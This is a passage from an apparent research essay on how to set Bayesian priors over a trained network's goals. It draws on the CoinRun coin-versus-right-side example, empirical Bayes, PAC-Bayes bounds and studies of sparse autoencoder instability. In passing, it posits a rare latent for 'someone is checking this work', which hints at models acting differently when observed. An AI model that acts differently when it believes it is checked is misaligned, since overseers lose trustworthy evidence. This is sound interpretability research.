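Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, illustrate it with a detective who finds an expensive earring and some hair at a crime scene and concludes that a rich visitor is the most plausible murderer. If the detective then cites the earring and hair as further support, the calculation squares their likelihood ratio. The remedy is a counterfactual prior, the probability the detective would have given each suspect without this evidence.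 Steele and Werndl admit that it isn't clear how to construct one.

Steele and Werndl argue that using the same data for two purposes, or double counting, isn't wrong in itself. Climate scientists often say that data used to tune a model can't also support it. Under Bayes' rule, however, tuning a model means comparing versions of it with different settings, and a single use of the data can both rank those versions and support one model over another. Likewise, an analyst can use the same behaviour to estimate a goal's weights and to compare one-feature goals with two-feature goals, as long as the priors for both kinds of goal don't depend on that behaviour. In *Model-Selection Theory* (2015), Steele and Werndl conclude that the intuitions behind a blanket rule against double counting are too crude.

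Splitting the data is a safe way to let some of it shape the prior. Suppose the behaviour consists of three independent observations, each favouring "go right" by 2 to 1. The analyst can use one to move the prior from even odds to 2 to 1, and the other two as evidence worth 4 to 1. The result is 8 to 1, the same as from using all three as evidence. Gelman, Robert and Rousseau (2010), in *Inherent Difficulties of Non-Bayesian Likelihood-based Inference*, give the general formula. For independent observations $x$, divided into $x_1$ and $x_2$,

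$$\underbrace{\pi(\theta)\,f(x_1\mid\theta)}_{\text{new prior}}\times f(x_2\mid\theta)=\pi(\theta)\,f(x\mid\theta).$$

The posterior therefore doesn't depend on which observations went into the prior. Putting all three into the prior and then counting them again would give 64 to 1.

Splitting up recordings of an agent's behaviour doesn't remove the circularity in a prior built on its features, because all of the agent's training shaped the weights that produce those features. The analyst would have to split the training itself, for example by training a second agent on different levels and using its features. But the prior would then no longer be built on the first agent's own features, and the second agent would still have seen coins only at the right-hand end of its levels.

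### Features from an earlier checkpoint

A prior taken from a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, can come closer to the detective's counterfactual prior. For a language model, the analyst could use the features from before fine-tuning, as in several experiments from the previous section. Behaviour the model learned later can't have influenced those features.

This works only if, at some stage of training, the network has useful features but hasn't yet acquired the goal. An agent that learns CoinRun from scratch may have no such stage, because it starts with random features and learns to detect coins while it learns what to do about them.

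An early checkpoint also lacks any features that form later. Suppose it has 1,024 features but none for coins, and describing a coin takes five of them. In the counting scheme, the prior odds against "get the coin" are then 9 billion to 1. Suppose also that the finished agent has developed a coin feature and pursues coins. If a coin-seeking agent catches 95% of moved coins and a right-seeking agent 55%, as assumed earlier, the finished agent would have to catch 42 in a row before "get the coin" became the more probable goal. If no combination of the early features can describe a coin, no amount of behaviour could make "get the coin" the more probable goal.

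One compromise is for the analyst to reserve 1% of the prior probability, before looking at the finished network, for goals that need features the network hasn't learned yet. If training then adds 100 features, the analyst can give each of the new one-feature goals a prior of 1 in 10,000. Training still influences this part of the prior, but it can't move more than the reserved 1%.

### When a prior may depend on data

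Empirical Bayes is the standard method for estimating a prior from data. In its original form, it needs many similar experiments. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2025) gives the example of a company that tests a series of drugs, each with its own cure rate. The company can use all the trials to estimate the distribution of cure rates across drugs, then use that distribution as the prior for each drug. If the estimate is accurate, the posterior probabilities match real frequencies.

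To apply this to goals, researchers could train 200 agents the same way and test what each one pursues. If 150 go right and 50 get the coin, the prior odds for an agent trained this way are 3 to 1 in favor of going right. It hardly matters if the agent under study is one of the 200, because leaving it out would only change the counts to, say, 149 and 50. *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework* (2016) makes the same point about large collections of measurements.

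With only one network, there is no such distribution to estimate. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024), in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*, point out that a single fixed unknown has no true prior. Analysts often still choose the prior under which the data are most probable. Rizzelli and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions and with enough data, this method selects the prior in the chosen family that gives the true value the highest density. A few dozen test levels may not be enough data for this result to apply.

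The estimated prior can also become far too certain. Rognon-Vael and Rossell warn that it may assign probability 0 or 1 to a parameter being zero. If an analyst estimated the spike-and-slab prior's $\pi$ from one agent's behaviour and got 0, the prior would allow only the goal with no features. Even when the estimate is less extreme, empirical Bayes posteriors are often too narrow and off-centre, according to *Implications of uniformly distributed, empirically informed priors for phylogeographical model selection* (2014).

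The risk grows with the number of things the analyst estimates. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021), Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk studied a method in which a neural network computes the features for a Bayesian predictor and the usual empirical Bayes criterion sets the network's weights. On a simple problem with 200 data points, the method produced a jagged curve and overfitted more than an ordinary network with the same feature extractor. They consider the criterion generally reliable for choosing a few settings.

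In *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025), Wilson, Hu and colleagues, who introduced the method, dispute the explanation for this failure but agree that the criterion can favour settings that predict new data badly. One remedy they recommend is a conditional version of the criterion, which scores part of the data given the rest and so resembles splitting. A feature dictionary has very many adjustable weights, so an analyst who kept adjusting them until the dictionary fitted one agent's behaviour would risk overfitting in the same way.

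PAC-Bayes theory gives a precise condition for using a prior that depends on the data. The theory limits how many errors a randomised classifier will make on new data, given its errors on $m$ training examples. The limit includes a penalty for how far the distribution over classifiers after training, $Q$, has moved from a prior, $P$. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy start from a version in which the penalty is

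$$\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}$$

and the limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The prior may depend on the process that generates the data, but not on the $m$ examples themselves.

Dziugaite and Roy prove that the prior may depend on the examples too if the procedure for choosing it is $\varepsilon$-differentially private. This means that replacing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. In return, the penalty grows by a negligible change in the logarithm plus

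$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and no training errors, this addition alone allows an error rate of up to 0.6% on new data if $\varepsilon=0.1$, and up to 40% if $\varepsilon=1$. The procedure must therefore depend very little on any individual example, which is hard to achieve in practice.

A simpler method is to split the sample, using one part to define the prior and the other to compute the bound, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) describes. In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds*, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) trained a network on the first part of the data, centred the prior on the resulting weights, and computed the bound on the rest. This is close to taking features from an early checkpoint. In one experiment on handwritten digits, using 70% of the data for the prior lowered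 the guaranteed error rate from 30.3% to 3.1%, and the actual error rate on test images from 11.6% to 2.2%.

These results don't directly justify a goal prior. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior that meets its condition, whether or not that prior expresses a belief. Differential privacy also limits dependence on individual training examples, whereas the concern here is dependence on a pattern they all share. Removing one CoinRun level out of 100,000 would hardly change an agent's features, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every level, and this regularity shaped both the features and the behaviour. A prior could therefore meet the privacy condition and still lead the analyst to odds of 64 to 1.

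### Is it empty to say that networks learn simple goals?

A network usually has features for whatever it pursues, so if "simple" means "easy to express in the features this network has", almost any goal it acquires will count as simple. Carlsmith contrasts trivial simplicity, where "simpler" only means "more probable", with Occam's razor, the substantive claim that hypotheses simpler by some independent measure are more likely to be true.

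Carlsmith gives the example of a town of a thousand people, each equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half, so it takes about one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" takes more. Calling the first hypothesis simpler would only restate the probabilities.

The claim about the finished network has some content, because the network's goal could turn out to need many features, as the maze agent's pursuit of cheese might, or to have none. But the claim can't explain why a network acquired one goal rather than another, because training may have created the short description along with the goal.

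To predict a network's goal, the analyst has to measure simplicity without using the outcome. Carlsmith's two measures, program length and parameter count, are candidates, and so is extractability before training. A definition of simplicity that meets this condition isn't trivial, because its predictions can fail. Suppose a prior based on extractability favors one of two goals that earn the same reward by 8 to 1. If researchers repeat the training 20 times, that goal should win about 18 times. If it wins only 10, the result is about 11,000 times more probable under even odds than under the prior, and the analyst should give up the prior.

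### Human choices in the dictionary

Learned features were meant to keep the prior from depending on human concepts. People or language models usually label the latents, but the labels themselves don't affect the prior. Specifying latent 417 out of 1,024 takes 10 bits whether its label is right, wrong or missing.

The labels affect the prior if the analyst discards latents that nobody can label. Keeping only 256 of the 1,024 shortens every remaining one-feature goal by 2 bits and gives no probability to a goal based on something like AlphaZero's unnamed chess concept. An analyst can avoid this by computing the posterior before reading the labels.

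Choosing the dictionary's training texts is a bigger problem. A sparse autoencoder is trained to minimise its average error over those texts, so a latent for something that rarely appears in them does little to reduce that error. Suppose a language model has a feature for "someone is checking this work", which is active on 1 in 100,000 tokens of web text but 1 in 100 tokens of its records as an agent. If a latent for this feature reduces the error by the same amount each time it is active, it reduces the average error a thousand times as much on the agent records. Because the number of latents is limited, a dictionary trained on web text might leave it out. Wang and colleagues reasonably trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, but that choice still depended on a human view of what matters.

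A dictionary trained on the inputs an agent encounters depends on the agent's behaviour, so it is less neutral than it seems. A CoinRun agent that turns back for coins will see more frames with a coin nearby than one that runs past them, so its dictionary is more likely to include a latent for coins. The analyst would then count the same behaviour twice, once in the dictionary and again in the likelihood. The analyst would do better to fix a broad set of inputs before looking at the behaviour, and to state how they were chosen.

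### Features that assume which goals are likely

Choosing features can presuppose a view of which goals are likely, even without labels. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) shows this for zero-shot reinforcement learning, where an agent first learns about an environment without rewards and must then act well as soon as someone specifies a reward.

The agent summarises the reward as a few numbers, usually by averaging the reward times each feature over all states and then rescaling. It then follows a policy prepared for that summary. Many rewards share a summary, so the best features depend on which rewards are likely. Ollivier starts with a prior over rewards and derives the features from it.

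Suppose an agent can jump to any of five squares and has room for only one feature. If each square's reward is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution, a feature with values such as $(1,0,0,0,-1)$ is best. The summary then shows which of two squares has the higher reward, and the agent goes there. If only one random square has a reward, any feature with a different value on every square, such as $(-2,-1,0,1,2)$, is enough to identify it. The table compares the two features, and its Gaussian rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

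| Feature | Average reward with Gaussian rewards | Single targets found |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0,0,-1)$ | 0.56 | 60% |
| $(-2,-1,0,1,2)$ | 0.50 | 100% |

Some methods assume a prior over rewards without stating it. Ollivier shows that successor features, a common approach to zero-shot reinforcement learning, are justified if rewards are independent noise at every state. This justification generally fails if the reward is a single target.

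Linear goals of the form $R(x)=\theta\cdot\phi(x)$ also involve such an assumption. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, the scores of two outcomes have covariance

$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(R(x),R(x')\big)=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x').$$

The features therefore determine which outcomes a goal is likely to value together. Doubling the scale of one feature quadruples its contribution to the variance of the score, which has the same effect as assuming that the network's goal is likely to give that feature more weight. Bou and colleagues also made a choice about likely goals when they gave every dimension the same spread.

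The circularity is harmless if the analyst states the assumption and doesn't later cite the prior as independent evidence for it. The features also need not encode detailed expectations about goals. Ollivier notes that the way an environment works can produce informative features even when the prior over rewards is uninformative, and an autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations without using any reward.

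The prior has to stay fixed while the analyst chooses the features. Ollivier finds that a wider class of Gaussian priors would justify the same formula as independent noise. But Ollivier can't use this class to find the best features, because the features determine which priors belong to it, and suggests mixing different kinds of fixed prior instead. An analyst who is unsure which goals are likely could do the same.

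### Using the finished network as evidence

An analyst doesn't have to throw away what the finished network's features reveal. They can keep a prior that doesn't depend on the network and treat the features as evidence. Let $B$ be the agent's behaviour and $F$ the fact that progress to the right is easy to read from its activations. Together they favour "go right" by

$$\frac{P(B,F\mid\text{right})}{P(B,F\mid\text{coin})}=\frac{P(B\mid\text{right})}{P(B\mid\text{coin})}\times\frac{P(F\mid B,\text{right})}{P(F\mid B,\text{coin})}.$$

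The last factor compares only agents that behave the same way. If these agents are equally likely to have the feature whatever their goal, the factor equals 1 and the feature adds no evidence about the goal.

Suppose $B$ and $F$ each occur in 80% of right-seeking agents and 10% of coin-seeking agents, so each alone favours "go right" by 8 to 1. The combined odds depend on how closely $B$ and $F$ are related.

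| Relation between feature and behaviour | Both occur if the goal is "right" | Both occur if the goal is "coin" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always occur together | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| Occur together in half of agents, independent in the rest | 72% | 5.5% | 13 to 1 |
| Independent once the goal is known | 64% | 1% | 64 to 1 |

The original answer of 64 to 1 would therefore be correct if the feature and the behaviour were independent given the goal. This is unlikely when the same training runs produced both, but the feature could still provide some evidence. The analyst could estimate how much from agents whose goals are known, such as the 200 in the empirical Bayes example.

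Deleting features can add evidence even if the analyst already knows exactly how the intact agent behaves. For example, the goal "go right" gains support if the agent wanders when the feature for rightward progress is deleted but keeps to its route when the coin feature is deleted.

Circularity can still do harm if the analyst uses the same behaviour to find a feature and then to confirm it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping. Suppose an agent misses the coin in some of ten test levels, and the analyst searches 1,024 latents for one that is active in exactly those levels. If each latent were equally likely to be on or off in each level, it would match all ten results with probability 1 in 1,024, so the search would find one match on average by chance.

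If the analyst fixes the prior before the search, the 10 bits needed to name a latent cancel the 1,024 to 1 evidence that a perfect match seems to provide over chance. If the analyst instead discards the latents that don't match and builds a new prior over the rest, this penalty disappears and the match looks like much stronger evidence than it is. Testing on ten new levels would probably reveal the mistake, since a random latent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching those as well.

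## How much does the choice of dictionary change the prior?

Two analysts who study the same network and count bits the same way can still disagree about which goal is simpler if they extracted different feature dictionaries. A different number of latents or a different random seed can be enough to cause the disagreement. Nobody appears to have measured how much a goal prior itself shifts, so estimates have to rely on worked examples and on studies of the dictionaries.

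### One agent, two dictionaries

Suppose an analyst trains two sparse autoencoders on the same CoinRun agent, one with 16,384 latents and one with 65,536. In the smaller dictionary, one latent is active whenever a coin is in view. No single latent tracks the right-hand end of the level, so "go right" needs two, one for the long wall and one for the flat ground in front of it. The larger dictionary has a latent for this combination, but it has three latents for coins: one for coins on the ground, one for coins on platforms and one for coins at the edge of the screen. (The dictionaries are invented, and the bits cover only the names of the latents.)

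| Dictionary | "Get the coin" | "Go right" | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 latents | 1 latent, 14 bits | 2 latents, 27 bits | 8,192 to 1 for "get the coin" |
| 65,536 latents | 3 latents, 45.4 bits | 1 latent, 16 bits | 716 million to 1 for "go right" |

Switching dictionaries changes the odds by a factor of 5.9 trillion, even though the network is the same. Under the miss rates assumed earlier, each missed coin multiplies the odds on "go right" by nine, so the agent would have to miss more than 13 coins in a row to shift the odds as much.

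This gap exists partly because each goal is allowed only one description. A goal's prior should be the sum over all the descriptions that express it. If 30 different sets of three latents described "get the coin" equally well, the odds against it would fall from 716 million to 24 million. That removes only about 5 of the 29 bits, so adding up these long descriptions doesn't make up for the lack of a short one.

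Accepting an approximate description can help much more. Suppose the latent for coins on the ground covers 90% of coins. A goal that uses only this latent takes 16 bits, the same as "go right", but fits a coin-seeking agent slightly worse because it gives the agent no reason to pursue the other coins. In levels with those coins, its predicted chance of a catch is 55%, the rate assumed for a right-seeking agent, instead of 95%. About five of fifty test levels would have such coins. If the agent catches all five, the approximate goal fits worse than the exact one by a factor of $(0.95/0.55)^5$, so the penalty for splitting the coin falls from 716 million to about 15.

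This works only if one latent covers most of the coins. If each of the three latents covers a third, a goal based on one of them ignores the coin in about 33 of the 50 levels, and the factor is about 68 million. The effect of the dictionary therefore depends on how unevenly it divides a concept, which researchers can measure in real dictionaries.

### Rotating, rescaling and duplicating features

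For a Gaussian prior, there is an exact formula for the effect of changing the features. Suppose the new features are weighted sums of the old ones, $\phi'=A\phi$ for some matrix $A$. The analyst gives the new weights $\theta'$ independent Gaussian priors with variance $\sigma^2$. A goal's score is then

$$R(x)=\theta'\cdot\phi'(x)=\theta'\cdot A\phi(x)=(A^{\top}\theta')\cdot\phi(x),$$

so the same goal has weights $\theta=A^{\top}\theta'$ on the old features, and their covariance is

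$$\operatorname{Cov}(\theta)=A^{\top}(\sigma^2 I)A=\sigma^2A^{\top}A.$$

If $A$ is a rotation, $A^{\top}A$ is the identity matrix and the prior stays the same. If $A$ multiplies one feature by 10, the prior variance of the weight on the original feature is multiplied by 100. If $A$ lists a feature $m$ times, the variance is multiplied by $m$, because the goal's total weight on the feature is the sum of $m$ independent weights.

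Standardising features, as Bou and colleagues did, is one such rescaling. Suppose each latent is either on, with value 1, or off, with value 0. A latent that is on for a fraction $p$ of inputs has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and dividing the latent by this multiplies the prior variance of its original weight by $1/(p(1-p))$. The factor is 4 for a latent that is on for half of inputs and about 10,000 for one that is on for one input in 10,000. Standardising therefore amounts to assuming that rare features, when present, are likely to matter far more to the network than common ones.

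A sparse prior does change under rotation. Take two features, coin and wall, and rotate them by 45° to get

$$\phi'_1=\frac{\text{coin}+\text{wall}}{\sqrt2},\qquad \phi'_2=\frac{\text{coin}-\text{wall}}{\sqrt2}.$$

"Get the coin" had weights $(1,0)$ and now has weights of about $(0.71,0.71)$, while an equal mixture of coin and wall has gone from $(0.71,0.71)$ to $(1,0)$. Before counting the sizes of the weights, the spike-and-slab prior with $\pi=1/1024$ favored the coin by 1,023 to 1, and it now favors the mixture by the same odds.

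This rotation changes the Laplace prior less, because the sum of absolute weights for the coin rises only from 1 to 1.41. But if a rotation spreads the coin evenly over 1,024 features, the sum rises to 32, and with $b=1$ the density falls by a factor of about 29 trillion.

The choice of prior also determines how far the odds reverse between the two dictionaries in the example. If every latent a goal uses has weight 1, the Gaussian prior with $\sigma=1$ favours "get the coin" by 1.6 to 1 in the smaller dictionary and "go right" by 2.7 to 1 in the larger one. The Laplace prior with $b=1$ favours the same goals by 2.7 to 1 and 7.4 to 1. A single missed coin outweighs any of these odds. A prior strong enough to support strong conclusions about simplicity also makes the choice of dictionary matter a great deal.

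The formula applies only if every new feature is a weighted sum of old ones. In real dictionaries, a larger autoencoder can also pick up information that a smaller one leaves out.

### What a larger dictionary adds, splits and combines

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same features. They trained eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. They then moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a procedure they call stitching, and measured the effect on reconstruction error. A latent that reduces the error carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that increases it carries information the smaller dictionary already represented.

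Leask and colleagues found that some latents in a larger dictionary closely match latents in a smaller one, while others don't. A quick test is the cosine similarity between decoder columns, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the next smaller one, and adding those 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. A goal based on that latent has a short description in the larger dictionary but possibly not in the smaller one. The threshold for a close match is a matter of judgement, and Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B.

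Larger dictionaries also combine features, because training rewards using few latents at a time. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent a blue square with one. In the counting scheme, the small dictionary makes "blue things" 2.5 times as probable a goal as "blue squares". The larger one makes "blue squares" 9.3 times as probable as "blue things", because "blue squares" needs one latent and "blue things" needs three.

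To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, they trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them for each latent. It described the latent for Albert Einstein with units for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given such descriptions, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

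Naming the Einstein latent takes 15.6 bits in the larger dictionary. Naming its six components in the meta-SAE's vocabulary takes 57.5 bits, while naming "science" alone takes 11.2. These components only approximate the latent, since the meta-SAE accounts for 55% of the variance in the decoder columns. Shi and colleagues also point out that the meta-SAE reconstructs only the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't show how the network uses Einstein or science.

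A concept can also split because splitting lowers the autoencoder's training loss, even when the network has no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, across a wide range of sparsity penalties. An analyst who relied on the loss would pick the larger dictionary and give each feature many overlapping descriptions.

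The number of latents a dictionary devotes to a direction need not reflect that direction's importance to the network either. Shi and colleagues cite a case in which an ordinary autoencoder assigned 593 latents to a single direction that had no functional effect after the first position in the text. An autoencoder trained to preserve the network's output assigned it two. If these latents were exact copies, the formula above would make the Gaussian prior variance along that direction about 300 times as large with the first dictionary as with the second. They aren't exact copies, so the real difference is probably smaller, but the first dictionary's prior would still favour goals about something that mostly has no effect on what the network does.

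### Latents that miss some of their own examples

In the CoinRun example, a latent that covered 90% of coins greatly reduced the penalty for splitting. Real latents often have gaps like this. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied whether latents track a word's first letter, which is easy to check. They used dictionaries with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B.

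Some letters had more than one latent. One of the smaller dictionaries had two for "starts with L", one for the lowercase letter and one for the capital. A classifier detected L much better with two latents than with one, while a second latent made little difference for N. The counting scheme would therefore assign 14 bits to a goal about words starting with N and 27 bits to the same goal for L, making the N goal 8,192 times as probable. Nothing else about the model suggests that the N goal would be more likely.

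This kind of splitting is easy to spot, but Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they call absorption. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector scores 1). But it did not activate on the word "short". A different latent, specific to "short", activated instead and supplied the information about the first letter. This second latent pointed only weakly in the "starts with S" direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, which made up for the difference. When the researchers removed its component in that direction, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

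Absorption happens because it saves an active latent. Suppose a coin is in view in 10% of frames, and in a fifth of those frames it is in mid-air. A dictionary with one latent for coins and another for being in mid-air has on average

$$0.08\times1+0.02\times2=0.12$$

of these latents active per frame. The autoencoder can instead let the second latent stand for "coin in mid-air", with a decoder column that adds both directions, and switch the coin latent off in those frames. The reconstruction is just as good, and the average falls to 0.10. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only together with another, as "short" does with "starts with S".

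Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. Average rates reached about 35% in the broad comparison, according to Shi and colleagues. The rates depend on hand-chosen thresholds and concern only spelling.

For a goal prior, absorption makes a general concept look like either a short goal with exceptions or a very long goal. If 20 word-specific latents had each absorbed a part of "starts with S", naming all 21 latents out of 16,384 would take about 228 bits, against 14 for the main latent alone. Using only the main latent is the sensible approximation, but the analyst then has to expect odd exceptions. If another latent had absorbed mid-air coins, an agent that pursues every coin would seem to go after those for no reason. Looking at the frames where the main coin latent is most active wouldn't reveal the problem, because all of those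 frames contain coins.

### The same dictionary with a different random seed

Even with a fixed dictionary size and training method, an analyst could get different latents from one run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained nine autoencoders on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. All nine saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

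| Network | Latents | Result of changing the seed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (Leask and colleagues) | 3,072 | 94% have a match |
| Pythia 160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | 42% shared between two runs |
| Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,072 | 30% shared between two runs |

About 35% of the latents in a Pythia dictionary appeared in none of the other eight dictionaries. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so an analyst couldn't dismiss them all as noise. A goal that depends on such a latent would take one latent to describe in one run and might take several in the next.

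The table mixes different kinds of autoencoder. The 94% comes from small autoencoders trained with a penalty on the total activity of their latents. Paulo and Belrose mostly used the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active latents on each input. They found that TopK dictionaries depend more on the seed than those trained with a penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Overlap between seeds fell as dictionaries grew, but rose with longer training.

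*Position* (2025) argues more optimistically that researchers can make dictionaries consistent by choosing the right architecture. It reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched TopK latents from different runs. The average could be this high even if a substantial minority of latents had no good match.

In a much larger comparison, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 to examine which latents are unstable. A typical latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser matching rule that compares only decoder columns. About 52% of latents reappeared in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. Longer training lowered the unstable share, but only to about 8%. An older design with a penalty on total activity had almost no unstable latents, but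 its reconstructions were worse.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effects of switching off random stable latents and switching off unstable ones, using four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Losing the unstable latents did far less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Many of the unstable latents responded to word fragments or punctuation.

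This is reassuring for goals that rest on common concepts, but less so for goals that rest on rare ones, because the test measures the average effect over ordinary text. Switching off a rare feature such as "someone is checking this work" would hardly change that average, even if the feature changed the model's behaviour every time it was active. Rare features are also the ones that tend to be unstable.

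Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space, but their individual directions differ. They reproduced this in an artificial example with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly but recovered the 20 in the plane in only about a quarter of runs, as if each run had used different axes for the plane. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a real model.

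If they are right, changing the seed partly amounts to the rotation described above. A Gaussian prior would then be fairly robust to the change, but a sparse prior could give different results from one seed to the next. The formula applies only roughly, because latents can't be negative and are computed by a nonlinear encoder, so one run's latents aren't exact rotations of another's.

### Readable latents from networks that have learned nothing

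An autoencoder can produce plausible latents even for a network that has learned nothing, so a dictionary of plausible latents may not tell an analyst what a network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent from text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in new text activated the latent.

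In many settings, especially for the larger models, descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. A control that replaced each word's input with fresh random noise scored little better than chance, so the method wasn't scoring everything highly. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that a random network largely preserves it.

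They did find that latents in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract features, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few words. An untrained CoinRun agent might similarly have a latent for the coin's yellow pixels. The counting scheme would give "get the coin" a short description in that dictionary, though the agent has no goals. A short description therefore can't by itself show that training made something available as a goal.

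Gerasimov and colleagues' stability test does better here. When they repeated it on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. An analyst could use the test to reject a dictionary that reflects only the structure of the data.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B while holding some parts at or near their random starting values. The other parts still learned, so the dictionaries weren't entirely random. These autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions of latents predict their activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting named concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits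 to the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues also mention a test of control over a specific circuit in which trained dictionaries clearly beat ones with fixed random directions. Still, an analyst can't take good scores on the standard tests as a sign that the latents are the network's own features.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real networks. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. If a real dictionary missed as many features as those three, more than nine in ten of the network's features would have no latent of their own. A goal based on one of those missing features would need a long description or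 have none, and the analyst would see nothing wrong in the reconstruction.

### Probes that find whatever is most prominent

Probes don't avoid the problem. Some researchers have tried to train probes without labels, by specifying a condition that the right direction should satisfy. The best-known method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for what a language model knows. It takes a yes-or-no question and forms two versions, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". A probe gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimises

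$$\big(p^+-(1-p^-)\big)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one, and the second penalizes probabilities near one half. The hope was that knowledge would satisfy these conditions and few other features would.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the question can make both terms zero. Let $h$ be 1 for questions with the property and 0 for the rest, and set $p^+=h$ and $p^-=1-h$. Knowledge and an arbitrary property therefore fit equally well, just as "get the coin" and "go right" both fit the training levels in CoinRun. Whatever decides between such alternatives acts as a prior, even if nobody specified one.

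In their experiments, prominence usually decided which feature a method found. They asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, about the sentiment of film reviews, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Unsupervised probes classified the reviews well without these words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance when the words were added. Two simpler methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and clustering, sorted the prompts by the added word instead. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, and some did so with 100% accuracy.

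In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the direction they found might only track whether the word for her opinion matched the proposed answer, rather than represent the opinion itself. For a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times, which also suggests that prominence matters.

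Even ordinary changes to the prompt's wording affected the probes. On questions that invite common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret each question literally made the probes more accurate, although this shouldn't change what the model knows. An analyst who looked for a network's goal with these probes could get a different candidate from each reasonable prompt.

PCA illustrates how closely this resembles choosing a Gaussian prior. PCA picks the direction along which the activations vary most, so multiplying one feature by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and can make PCA pick that feature's direction. In the earlier formula, the same rescaling multiplies the prior variance of the feature's weight by 100.

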